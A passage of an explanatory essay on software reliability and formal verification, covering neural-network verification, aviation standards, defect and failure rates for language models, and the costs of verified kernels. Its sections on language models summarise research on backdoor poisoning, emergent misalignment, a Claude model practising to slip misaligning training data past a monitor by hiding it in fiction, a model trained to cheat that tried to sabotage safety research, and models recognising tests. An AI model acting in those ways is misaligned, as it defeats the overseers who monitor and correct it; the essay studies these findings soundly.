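|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

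The VGG-16 cases involve small changes to a given picture, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller but harder to verify. They have only two or three layers and use a simplified form of the design behind today's language models. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these cases and removed the easiest ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this set contains almost none of the false properties that would expose a faulty tool, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

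Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. That is more than two million times as many as the competition's transformers and more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

Research on certifying language models has so far dealt with small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million weights, keeps predicting the same next word or word fragment when the numbers representing its input change very slightly. The method depends on a safety factor, which the researchers had to raise from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate false certificates. At one setting, this reduced the share of 50 inputs certified from 54 to 40 per cent. A factor chosen this way offers less assurance than a proof.

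Verification tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checked seL4's proof, so users have to trust the tool. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, the programming tool also used in the xv6 proof.

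### Why ACAS Xu was easier than most networks

ACAS Xu's five inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so a property can cover a whole class of encounters, such as every aircraft between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away in certain directions. The developers also had the original table, which showed what the networks were supposed to do, so they could tell that the counterexample to property 8 was an error in the network.

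An image classifier has neither advantage. Nobody can write inequalities on thousands of pixels that describe every picture of a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same answer for a particular picture and for every picture that differs from it by no more than a small amount at each pixel. The proof does not show that this answer is correct, and it does not cover pictures that differ by more.

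Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but proofs still succeed for only some inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, trained on a collection of small photographs in ten classes called CIFAR-10, classified 84 per cent of test pictures correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent of the test pictures would still be classified correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

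One way around the problem is to describe pictures with fewer numbers. The image generators in the competition take a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings, and produce a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. Tools can prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every input in a range, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

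### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat weights and inputs as exact numbers, but computers round the result of almost every calculation. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error was too large. These checks increase confidence in the results but, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge, do not guarantee them.

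The network also rounds numbers when it runs, so it can differ from the ideal network in the proof. Bentley's proof of binary search had the same weakness, since it assumed whole numbers of unlimited size. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate proofs about neural networks in practice. They found small changes to pictures that made a classifier fail, even though a verifier had certified it as safe against such changes to those pictures.

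Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Its organisers used to accept counterexamples that fell slightly outside a property's limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they began checking the inputs exactly and running each network on a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on how someone runs the network.

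For ACAS Xu, engineers could reduce the danger by proving each property with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

### One advisory is not a flight

Even a perfect proof of all ten properties would not show that ACAS Xu prevents collisions. Property 3, for example, covers another aircraft approaching almost head-on from 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, when one aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet within

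1,800 / (980 + 960) ≈ 0.93 seconds.

A sharp turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft only a little over 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but safety in such an encounter depends on what the system advised much earlier.

Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. They suggested combining their method with earlier work that had analyzed the original table to find situations where no collision could occur. A proof about a whole flight would need a model of how both aircraft move and how quickly they respond to an advisory. It would also have to cover switching between the 45 networks, because each new advisory can change which network runs next.

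Researchers have managed this kind of proof for simpler systems. In one set of 12 competition cases, tools had to determine whether a controller keeps a modeled system safe when it starts from any state in a given region. Three tools solved all 12. These systems have only two to six variables, and the proofs apply to real machines only as far as the models are accurate.

### Aviation rules for trained networks

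Aviation is adopting machine learning for tasks that conventional programs do poorly. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. But DO-178C calls for developers to trace requirements to code, and no single weight in a network implements a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examines why engineers cannot rely on existing standards for such systems and lists the concerns that a new standard must address.

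SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write that standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) invited comments on a draft and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which still lists the standard as a draft. A separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

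EASA, the European aviation regulator, published guidance in 2024 for networks that developers freeze after training. It does not cover networks that keep learning in service, or the most autonomous systems. Freezing matters because test results, proofs and hours of safe operation apply only to one set of weights. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

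Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that rules for developing networks can provide as much confidence as the rules for ordinary software. Confidence in a development process depends on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they would rather trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can override it.

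That approach suits ACAS Xu better than a self-driving car. ACAS Xu receives distances and speeds as numbers, which an ordinary program can check against fixed limits. A program guarding a self-driving car needs the positions of the other vehicles, and it may need another neural network to find them.

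## Large language models and whether defect rates apply to learned weights

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Verification tools can prove very little about a network of this size, so people looking for a measure of its flaws sometimes borrow one from ordinary software. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights counted as a line of code, Holzmann's rule of thumb of one defect per thousand lines would give it

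175,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 175 million defects.

### The argument from size

In 2022 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, looked for a way to explain the dangers of AI without talk of superintelligent agents. *Reframing the AI Risk* proposes treating AI models as software products whose quality nobody can vouch for. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary programs are full of mistakes, and any line could hide a serious one.
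2. Engineers keep the number down by reading, testing and repairing the code.
3. A trained model has billions of weights that no person wrote and nobody can read as code.
4. It therefore probably hides a vast number of flaws, which its makers cannot find by inspection.

Ruthenis thinks most people would call it madness to let a program run critical infrastructure if nobody had audited it or could repair it.

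The second and third steps are enough to show that a model lacks assurance, since its makers cannot do the work that normally justifies confidence. But these steps do not show that the model has many defects. Bloch's repaired binary search may have been perfect even though he could not be sure it was. Concluding that an unaudited model is full of flaws requires assuming that flaws grow in proportion to the number of weights, as they do with lines of code.

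One reader of Ruthenis's essay called talk of "bugs" in AI dangerously misleading, because it implies that people know what they want an AI to do and only need to program it more carefully. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, another LessWrong essay, discusses beliefs that are true of ordinary software but false of AI, such as the belief that vulnerabilities come from mistakes in the code. A model can behave badly even if the code that trains and runs it has no mistakes.

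### Lines, defects, specifications and repairs

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, separates a model into three levels in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). People write the training code, which determines how the network learns. The weights store what it has learned. The activations are the temporary numbers it computes while handling an input. Only the training code has lines in the usual sense. Holzmann's rule may well apply to that code, but applying it there doesn't give a count of flaws in the weights.

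The number of weights is also a poor measure of how much a network does. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh set about 60 per cent of the weights to zero in a language model of GPT-3's size, and it predicted text almost as well as before. Estimating defects from the number of weights would imply that this removed about 105 million of them.

Defining a defect in learned weights is just as hard. Bloch could point to the faulty line in his binary search, but when a language model invents a court case, thousands or millions of weights may have contributed, and those weights also help produce correct answers.

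Calling an answer wrong requires a specification, and developers have only loose ones. Bloomfield and Rushby quote one of the principles Anthropic used in training its Claude models, which is to prefer the less harmful response while avoiding responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". Two careful judges could disagree about whether an answer complies. Sometimes the answer alone does not contain enough information to decide. For example, a model's rewrite of an essay could help a person writing in a second language or help a student plagiarize.

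Repairing a model also differs from repairing a conventional program. Bloch changed one expression, left the rest of his program alone, and could inspect the new line and reason about every list it might receive. Developers usually correct a model by training it further, which can change any of its weights and so any of its behaviour. This often works. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents devised training methods to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The methods improved scores on safety tests while preserving the model's abilities, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But test scores are evidence about only a sample of a model's behaviour.

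### How much damage a network tolerates

Pope's essay argues that machine learning is unlike computer security or rocket science, the two fields from which Yudkowsky often draws comparisons. Researchers can do things to a network that would wreck most engineered systems:

- They can swap two neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance.
- They can train copies of a model on different tasks, record how the weights changed for each task, and add the changes together to get a model that is good at several of them.
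- They can join part of one network to part of another without retraining.
- They can double a model's size or its training data, changing nothing else, and it will usually still work.

Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks, Pope points out, would make it explode.

Small changes to a network's weights also often cause a gradual loss of accuracy rather than a sudden failure. Ariane 5's software worked until one number passed 32,767, and then it failed completely. Companies routinely round all of a network's weights to fewer digits to save memory, and this usually makes its predictions only slightly worse. A small mistake in one weight therefore need not be a defect, as a small mistake in one line of code often is.

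A language model that tolerates most damage to its weights can still fail when it loses a single one. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found such a weight in Llama-7B, which has nearly 7 billion. Removing it left the model unable to write sensible text, while removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead did little harm. Nobody had designed this weight to be critical or documented that it was.

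Pope also says that larger models are more robust, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found no such benefit against sabotage. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents planted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The result also counts against the argument from size, since the larger models were no easier to compromise.

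### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A more worrying kind of fragility appears when developers fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

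The researchers had picked questions that drew out the behaviour, so the 20 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Their control experiments are more informative. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model had apparently learned from the assistant's bad faith, which a reviewer checking only the code would have missed.

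Other researchers have reproduced the effect in other settings. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also found it in reasoning models that learned by trial and error (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans describes a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks, which tried to sabotage real safety research when researchers asked it to help.

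*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation. A model can learn to misbehave in just the narrow situation it was trained on, but general misbehaviour fits the training examples better and survives more disturbance to the network. So the tolerance Pope describes protects whatever a network has learned, including bad behaviour.

Developers screen training data for harmful content, but screening can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment favoured the attacker,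 and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

An experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how hard it is to locate a flaw. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They called these lists "poisoned", although they contained no German. The same model, without the instruction, wrote "clean" lists for other users. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of the two and asked them ordinary questions that included the name Michael.

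| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% |

Neither kind of list had any effect alone. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example contains both the number task and the name, training tends to connect German with the task. Clean examples show the task without German, so training connects German with the name instead.

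The same thing happened with misbehaviour. The researchers used examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, under a prompt to care only about passing. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt at 6.7 per cent, about the same as in the original model. When they made up only a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate under a normal prompt did not change.

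The earlier formula for the failure rate added up the contributions of separate defects. These experiments have no separate defects to add up, because the same 5,000 lists are harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another. Inspecting each list, or each set of lists, would not reveal the flaw.

### Failures per conversation

Failure rate does not depend on finding the flaw. It requires only a definition of failure and a count of uses, so it applies to a language model as well as to a flight computer. Suppose a model has a serious failure in one conversation per million, and people have a billion conversations with it each day. The expected number of serious failures is

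1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 a day.

A person who had ten conversations a day would expect to wait about 270 years for one, but the developer has to plan for the thousand.

Developers can test a rate like this. By the 3/*T* rule from the discussion of airliners, 3 million test conversations without a serious failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Computers can run that many, but something has to judge them, usually another AI. If the judge misses half of the serious failures, a clean result shows only that the rate is below two in a million. If the judge also raises a false alarm once in 10,000 conversations, people will have 300 false alarms to check.

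Testing cannot practically demonstrate much lower rates. To limit the same model to one serious failure a year, its developer would need a rate of one in 365 billion conversations. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1.1 trillion conversations without a serious failure, or three years of public use.

The count also means little without details of the conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). That is one evaluation per 120 million transcripts. But a single outside partner had built all four, so this average is presumably far too low for that partner's tests and far too high elsewhere.

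### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Rare failures are in one way easier to estimate in language models than in aircraft, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to do so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used these probabilities from a small test to predict failures in wide use.

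For each test prompt, the researchers estimated the probability *p* of the harmful answer. Most prompts had a negligible *p*, and the danger came from the few with the highest values. With each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt shrank by a roughly constant factor, which they could estimate from the few riskiest prompts in a small sample.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 490 million chance of producing the harmful answer, so −ln *p* is 20. The pattern among the top prompts suggests that the riskiest prompt's −ln *p* shrinks by a factor of 1.585 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

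| Prompts | −ln *p* for the riskiest | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 1 in 490 million |
| 10,000 | 12.6 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 1 in 150 |

Testers who ran each of the 1,000 prompts a few times would almost certainly never see the harmful answer, but a million prompts from users would probably include one that produces it about once in 150 attempts.

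Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. This improves on counting failures, but the method still assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the pattern continues beyond the sample.

### What breaks the estimates

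The first assumption fails under distribution shift. Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness, which people often confuse. A reliable system does something consistently in a particular setting, and a robust one keeps doing it when the setting changes. A car might work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but hardly ever at high speed in cold rain. Byrnes is willing to believe that developers can make language models that reliable at a specific task. He doubts their robustness because they sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations, and users can trick every model built so far into breaking its rules.

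A failure rate measures reliability. The 3 million clean conversations provide no evidence about a kind of conversation missing from the test, however many more the testers run. A model with the backdoor from Clarke's experiment would pass every time if none of the test prompts mentioned Michael.

Users can also cause a shift deliberately. Suppose a certain wording makes a model fail, and people use it by accident in one conversation per million, causing 1,000 failures a day. If someone publishes the wording and 10,000 people each use it ten times a day, they will cause another 100,000 failures a day, although the model has not changed. Pope accepts that users behave like attackers. In computer security, he writes, a defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt.

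Pope argues that the process of training a model to have good values does not search for gaps in a developer's method, so a method that produces good values 99 per cent of the time is close to a full solution. He adds that good character does not require immunity to every input. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, and decent people try to avoid such situations. A model could likewise try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. This reasonably answers the claim that tricking a model once proves it is misaligned, but it does not lower the failure rate, which includes the harm that determined users get a well-meaning model to do. Pope also acknowledges that a sufficiently bad alignment failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI.

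Failures may also arrive together, because every copy of the model has the same weights. If failures were independent, the model with a billion daily conversations would have close to 1,000 every day, and its developer could prepare for them. Suppose instead that the model fails only on one day in a thousand, when some event in the news prompts an unusual question, and that one conversation in a thousand goes wrong that day. The average is still 1,000 failures a day, but a million happen at once after years without any. Testing before release would probably miss them. Using several different models might help, but they could share failures, as independently written programs do. Bloomfield and Rushby add that situations that are hard for every system do not seem to become much rarer as engineers collect more cases.

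A model may even be able to tell that it is in a test, which no flight computer can do. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as the more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it, but Clarke's experiment shows that training can link behaviour to a feature of the input without anyone intending it, and looking like a test is one such feature. If that happened, more testing would increase confidence in a failure rate that was wrong for real use.

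### Guards around a system nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely on a guard, a simpler component that can override the network, much like the monitors that aircraft designers already use. For example, an AI might fly a drone while a conventional navigation system keeps the drone inside a permitted block of airspace.

Many guards need more information about the world than that. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception would not have helped, because it would have checked the car's actions against incorrect information about the road.

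For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers like those in a nuclear power station. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, very simple and thoroughly checked, shuts it down. In a self-driving car, a second AI could catch many of the first one's mistakes, so that a conventional emergency brake would rarely act. This matters because sudden braking is itself dangerous. The second AI makes the car safer, but engineers cannot claim much assurance for it.

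Their 2024 description of language models is out of date. They regarded the models as largely statistical, with no explicit picture of the world, and expected them to fail often. Two years later, agents built on such models wrote the xv6 proof. That project still followed one of their main recommendations, which is to use AI where an independent tool, in this case Rocq, can check the result. It does not matter how an AI produced a plan, program or proof if a trustworthy checker accepts it. If the checker rejects it, the AI can use the error report to try again.

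The approach works less well as tasks become more open-ended. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the checking tool may be unable to analyse an unusual design, and that there may be no reliable tool for checking a business or military strategy. Human reviewers are a weak substitute, since people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. A general-purpose model is even harder to guard, because its hazards depend on what people use it for. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to let companies that build on a model add guards suited to their own applications.

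Bloomfield and Rushby do not think any of this extends to an AI that outperforms people across most tasks and can set its own goals. The danger would come less from faults than from the system achieving its goals, and they consider such a system infeasible to guard. Its safety would depend on whether its goals matched those of the people around it. They regard the technology as too uncertain for anyone to identify its hazards yet, so they offer no method for assuring it.

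## What the successes share in size, stability and cost

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using a small, thoroughly checked system to guard a complicated one. Most nearly error-free software is also small, and much of it changes slowly. Two more projects help explain why. CertiKOS is another operating-system kernel with a proof, and Tokeneer is a security program whose developers recorded how they spent their time.

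### CertiKOS and Tokeneer

Researchers at Yale University developed CertiKOS several years before the xv6 proof. Its verified kernel has about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code and runs on several processor cores at once. Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report in *PROMISE* that its proofs total nearly 200,000 lines, or about 30 lines of proof per line of code, close to seL4's 27.

The project took about four person-years. Half of that went into an earlier version without concurrency, and half into adding locks, multiple cores and other features. At the seL4 team's rate of $139,000 per person-year, the cost was

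4 × $139,000 / 6,500 lines ≈ $86 per line.

The proof exposed a bug that every test had missed. The kernel's locks work like numbered tickets at a shop counter, with each core taking the next number and waiting its turn. The code made a core wait while the number being served was less than its own. But the numbers have 32 bits, so the ticket after 4,294,967,295 is 0. A core holding ticket 0 would not wait, because no ticket number is less than 0, and it could take the lock while another core still held it.

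Tokeneer controls the door to a secure room by checking a visitor's smart card and fingerprint. The US National Security Agency had the British company Praxis rebuild part of it to see whether rigorous methods were affordable. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time wrote the 9,939-line core and some support software in 260 person-days. They wrote the core in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada with tools that can prove a program free of errors such as numerical overflow. They also proved some of the security properties, but not that the code does everything in its specification.

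With 220 working days in a year, 260 days is about 1.2 person-years. At seL4's cost per person-year, that is roughly $17 per line, a twentieth of seL4's cost for a weaker guarantee. Repetitive code also inflates the line count, which makes the cost per line look lower. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* points out that the program spells out the name of its log file 17 times where a loop would have done.

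Independent testers found no failures in the core, only two omissions from the user manual, so Barnes and colleagues reported zero defects per thousand lines. The complete project archive became public in 2008, and by 2011 other people had found five defects in the core, according to *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011). AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, lists four. Five defects in 9,939 lines is 0.5 per thousand lines, half of Holzmann's figure for ordinary software.

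Two of the five defects were harmless, but the other three could have made the system insecure. Barnes thinks the team could have caught one of the three with newer tools on their strictest setting, another by proving the remaining security properties, and the third by checking which code the tests had exercised. The project had a fixed time limit, and the team left some of this work undone.

### The cases side by side

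| System | Lines | Effort or budget | Cost per line | Defects found after release | Service | Changes to the code | What the assurance left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 420,000 | $35 million a year for the main team | $780 to $2,600 per changed line | Over 300 in the 1986 version | 1981–2011 | About a tenth per release | Tracing the vehicle's hazards to the code |
| Line 14 | 86,000 proved | 7 to 15 person-months of interactive proof; total unknown | Unknown | None reported in proved code | Since 1998 | None by 2016 | Two-thirds of the software; errors in the requirements |
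| seL4 | 8,700 | 25 person-years | $362 | At least three in verified configurations | Proved in 2009 | Regular releases | Caches, start-up code, timing |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 4 person-years | $86 | Not reported | Research | Not reported | Start-up code, disk driver |
| Tokeneer | 9,939 | 260 person-days | $17 | Five | Demonstration only | One new requirement during design | Fingerprint matching, encryption, devices |
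| xv6 | 6,657 | At most 0.6 person-years | $12 | Too early to tell | Teaching; proved in 2026 | 26 updates during the proof | Whether programs make progress; leaks between them |

Airliner software is missing because its suppliers rarely publish their costs.

The upper figure for the shuttle is based on Zelkowitz and Rus (2004). *Defect evolution in a product line environment* puts the outside checkers' budget at $3 million to $3.5 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the total for developing and assuring the software. The total was therefore between $100 million and $117 million, about three times what the main team received in 1996. Dividing it by the 44,840 lines that an average release changed gives $2,200 to $2,600 per line.

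The costs per line differ about 200-fold, but the difference is weak evidence of which team was most efficient. NASA's figure is in 1990s dollars and covers changes to a finished program, while the others cover new proofs or new programs. The best comparison between human teams is seL4 with CertiKOS, since both teams proved that a kernel of similar size meets its specification. Their costs per line still differ fourfold.

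### Why they are small

Research budgets are part of the reason these projects are small. Barnes and colleagues could not say whether their methods would work on very large systems, because finding out would take a large project, which researchers never have the money for. The table also lists only successes, so it cannot show how often small projects fail.

But large programs are also harder to get right, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the program does. A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might affect each other. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and 100 parts make 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Good design keeps most pairs from interacting, but somebody has to check that it does.

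A bug that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in xv6's file system shows how correct-looking steps can combine badly. The kernel keeps a record of each file and counts how many processes are using it:

1. Process A deletes a file and marks its record as free, but still counts as a user of the record.
2. Process B creates a new file, and the kernel gives it the same record. The count is now two.
3. Process B deletes its file. The count falls to one, so the kernel leaves the record for the last user to free.
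4. Process A stops using the record. It has already done its freeing, so it does not do it again.

The record now belongs to no file, but the kernel cannot reuse it until the machine restarts. A programmer who looked at either process alone would see nothing wrong.

People also have to understand what they are checking. Tokeneer's specification was about 100 pages long, and the NSA's reviewers could discuss it with someone fluent in the notation, on one occasion by phone. The shuttle's requirements filled 40,000 pages, far too many for one person to keep in mind. The CertiKOS team deliberately kept the definitions that readers must trust to about 1,400 lines. People writing a large proof face a similar difficulty. Ahn and colleagues count more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems in the seL4 project, connected in long chains across many files, and anyone writing a new proof has to find the right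 ones.

Designers therefore move as much as they can out of the critical part. Praxis decided on the first day what belonged in Tokeneer's core. Potts and colleagues argue that engineers could build a system of millions of lines and verify only a kernel and a few trusted components, which would total a few tens of thousands of lines. At $400 per line, 30,000 lines would cost $12 million. Holzmann recommends a similar approach for spacecraft, so that a failure in one part cannot spread to unrelated parts and a simpler module can take over from a complex one that fails.

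This saves money only if the parts outside cannot cause harm. On the Cambrian line, one fault in a system built to a lower standard disabled both the speed limits and the signallers' check on them.

Two of the successes, Line 14 and the shuttle, are large programs. Line 14's proved code is about ten times as long as seL4, and the B method has since produced a program of more than 300,000 lines of Ada. So proof can work for programs much larger than a microkernel when their structure is simple, as with Line 14's repeated cycle. The shuttle's program was larger still, but it is weaker evidence that a large program can have few defects. Its software never caused the loss of a crew, but its defect density in 1986 was about 0.7 per KLOC, which is higher than Tokeneer's.

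### Why they are stable

Changing a program can invalidate the evidence that it works. The shuttle team left minor flaws alone rather than risk a change, and even the more serious issues that the outside checkers raised stayed open for 284 days on average. Zelkowitz and Rus note that this would look like poor work in an ordinary project.

Old code also has the advantage that people have had time to find its errors. Zelkowitz and Rus traced 22 of the most serious issues the checkers raised to particular releases, and 10 were in code written before the checking began in 1988. *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today* credits the delay after the 1967 Apollo launchpad fire with giving programmers time to catch up and repair their software, as the delays after the loss of Challenger and Columbia later did for the shuttle.

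Even so, the core program that every shuttle mission shared changed by 6 per cent per release on average, and by as much as 10 per cent. If each release had changed a random 6 per cent of the lines, about 54 per cent (0.94¹⁰) would have remained untouched after ten releases. NASA managed these changes by spreading them across several releases and checking each one at great expense.

Tokeneer's team also coped with change. Partway through the design, the NSA tested the process by adding a requirement that a visitor whose card already held a valid entry certificate should not have to repeat the fingerprint check. The proofs of seL4 and xv6 have survived many updates. These cases suggest that code can change, provided somebody renews the evidence for it each time. Most of the successes changed slowly because renewing that evidence was expensive.

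Proof can reduce the work of renewing assurance after a system changes, because a computer can recheck the proof. Potts and colleagues contrast this with conventional certification, where people must re-examine the system after every change. Proof saves less work when the specification changes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found specification changes the slowest part of their project, because strengthening one guarantee about the kernel could affect many other files. Each attempt took about an hour, and they often discovered the problems one at a time.

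Reusing an old specification in a new place can cause problems. Abrial reports that engineers adapted the requirements for the Roissy airport shuttle from those of a similar line in Chicago, and discovered the resulting problems only when they built the formal model.

### What 50 million lines would cost

Suppose someone wanted to prove a system of 50 million lines, ten times the low end of Holzmann's guess for a return to the Moon. The seL4 proofs cost $362 per line for correctness and, according to Potts and colleagues, another $78 for security, so $400 is a reasonable round figure. If cost grew in proportion to size, the system would cost

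50,000,000 × $400 = $20 billion.

If cost grew with the square of size, the estimate would be very different. A kernel of 7,500 lines costs $3 million at $400 per line, so the large system would cost

$3 million × (50,000,000 / 7,500)² ≈ $133 trillion,

which is roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year.

The total falls if engineers can divide the system into independent parts and prove each one separately:

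| Lines in each part | Number of parts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 6,667 | $20 billion |
| 75,000 | 667 | $200 billion |
| 1 million | 50 | $2.7 trillion |
| 50 million | 1 | $133 trillion |

These totals leave out the cost of proving that the parts work together, but they show that the answer depends far more on how well the system can be divided into parts than on the cost per line of code.

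We cannot tell from the existing evidence which row is closest. The proved kernels all have between 6,500 and 8,700 lines, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how cost changes with size, and their costs per line differ 30-fold for other reasons. The Line 14 software is much larger, but it is a simpler kind of program and nobody has published its full cost. Its larger successor at Roissy needed less interactive proof, but its developers had better tools. The study that found proof size growing with the square of statement size covered individual lemmas, not whole systems. To settle the question, one team would have to verify similar programs of several sizes with the same tools.

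AI agents have made such an experiment affordable by sharply reducing the cost of writing and repairing proofs. At xv6's $12 per line, 50 million lines would cost $600 million if cost grew in proportion to size, but $4.5 trillion if it grew with the square of size. A fall from $400 to $12 per line would let the same budget cover a program 33 times as large if growth were proportional, but less than six times as large if cost grew with the square.

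Other parts of the work have changed less. On Tokeneer, coding and proof took 29 per cent of the effort, while requirements, specification and design took 37 per cent. If agents had done all the coding and proof without any human effort, the project would still have taken 185 of its 260 days.

Agents are beginning to help with design as well. One agent on the xv6 project spent about two days without making progress on the proofs for the part of the kernel that keeps disk data in memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had two other agents review its plan. The three exchanged about ten drafts in a few hours, and the original agent finished the proofs in about two more hours. People still had to notice that the agent was stuck and think of adding reviewers.

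### Removing defects and showing that they are gone

The cost per line usually covers both removing defects and showing that none remain. A team that wrote perfect code on its first attempt would still have to pay to show that it had no defects.

Tokeneer's testers had that job. They simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks and concluded, with 90 per cent confidence, that the software's reliability exceeded 0.9999. If that means at most one failure in 10,000 uses, the simplest test would need

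ln 10 / 0.0001 ≈ 23,000

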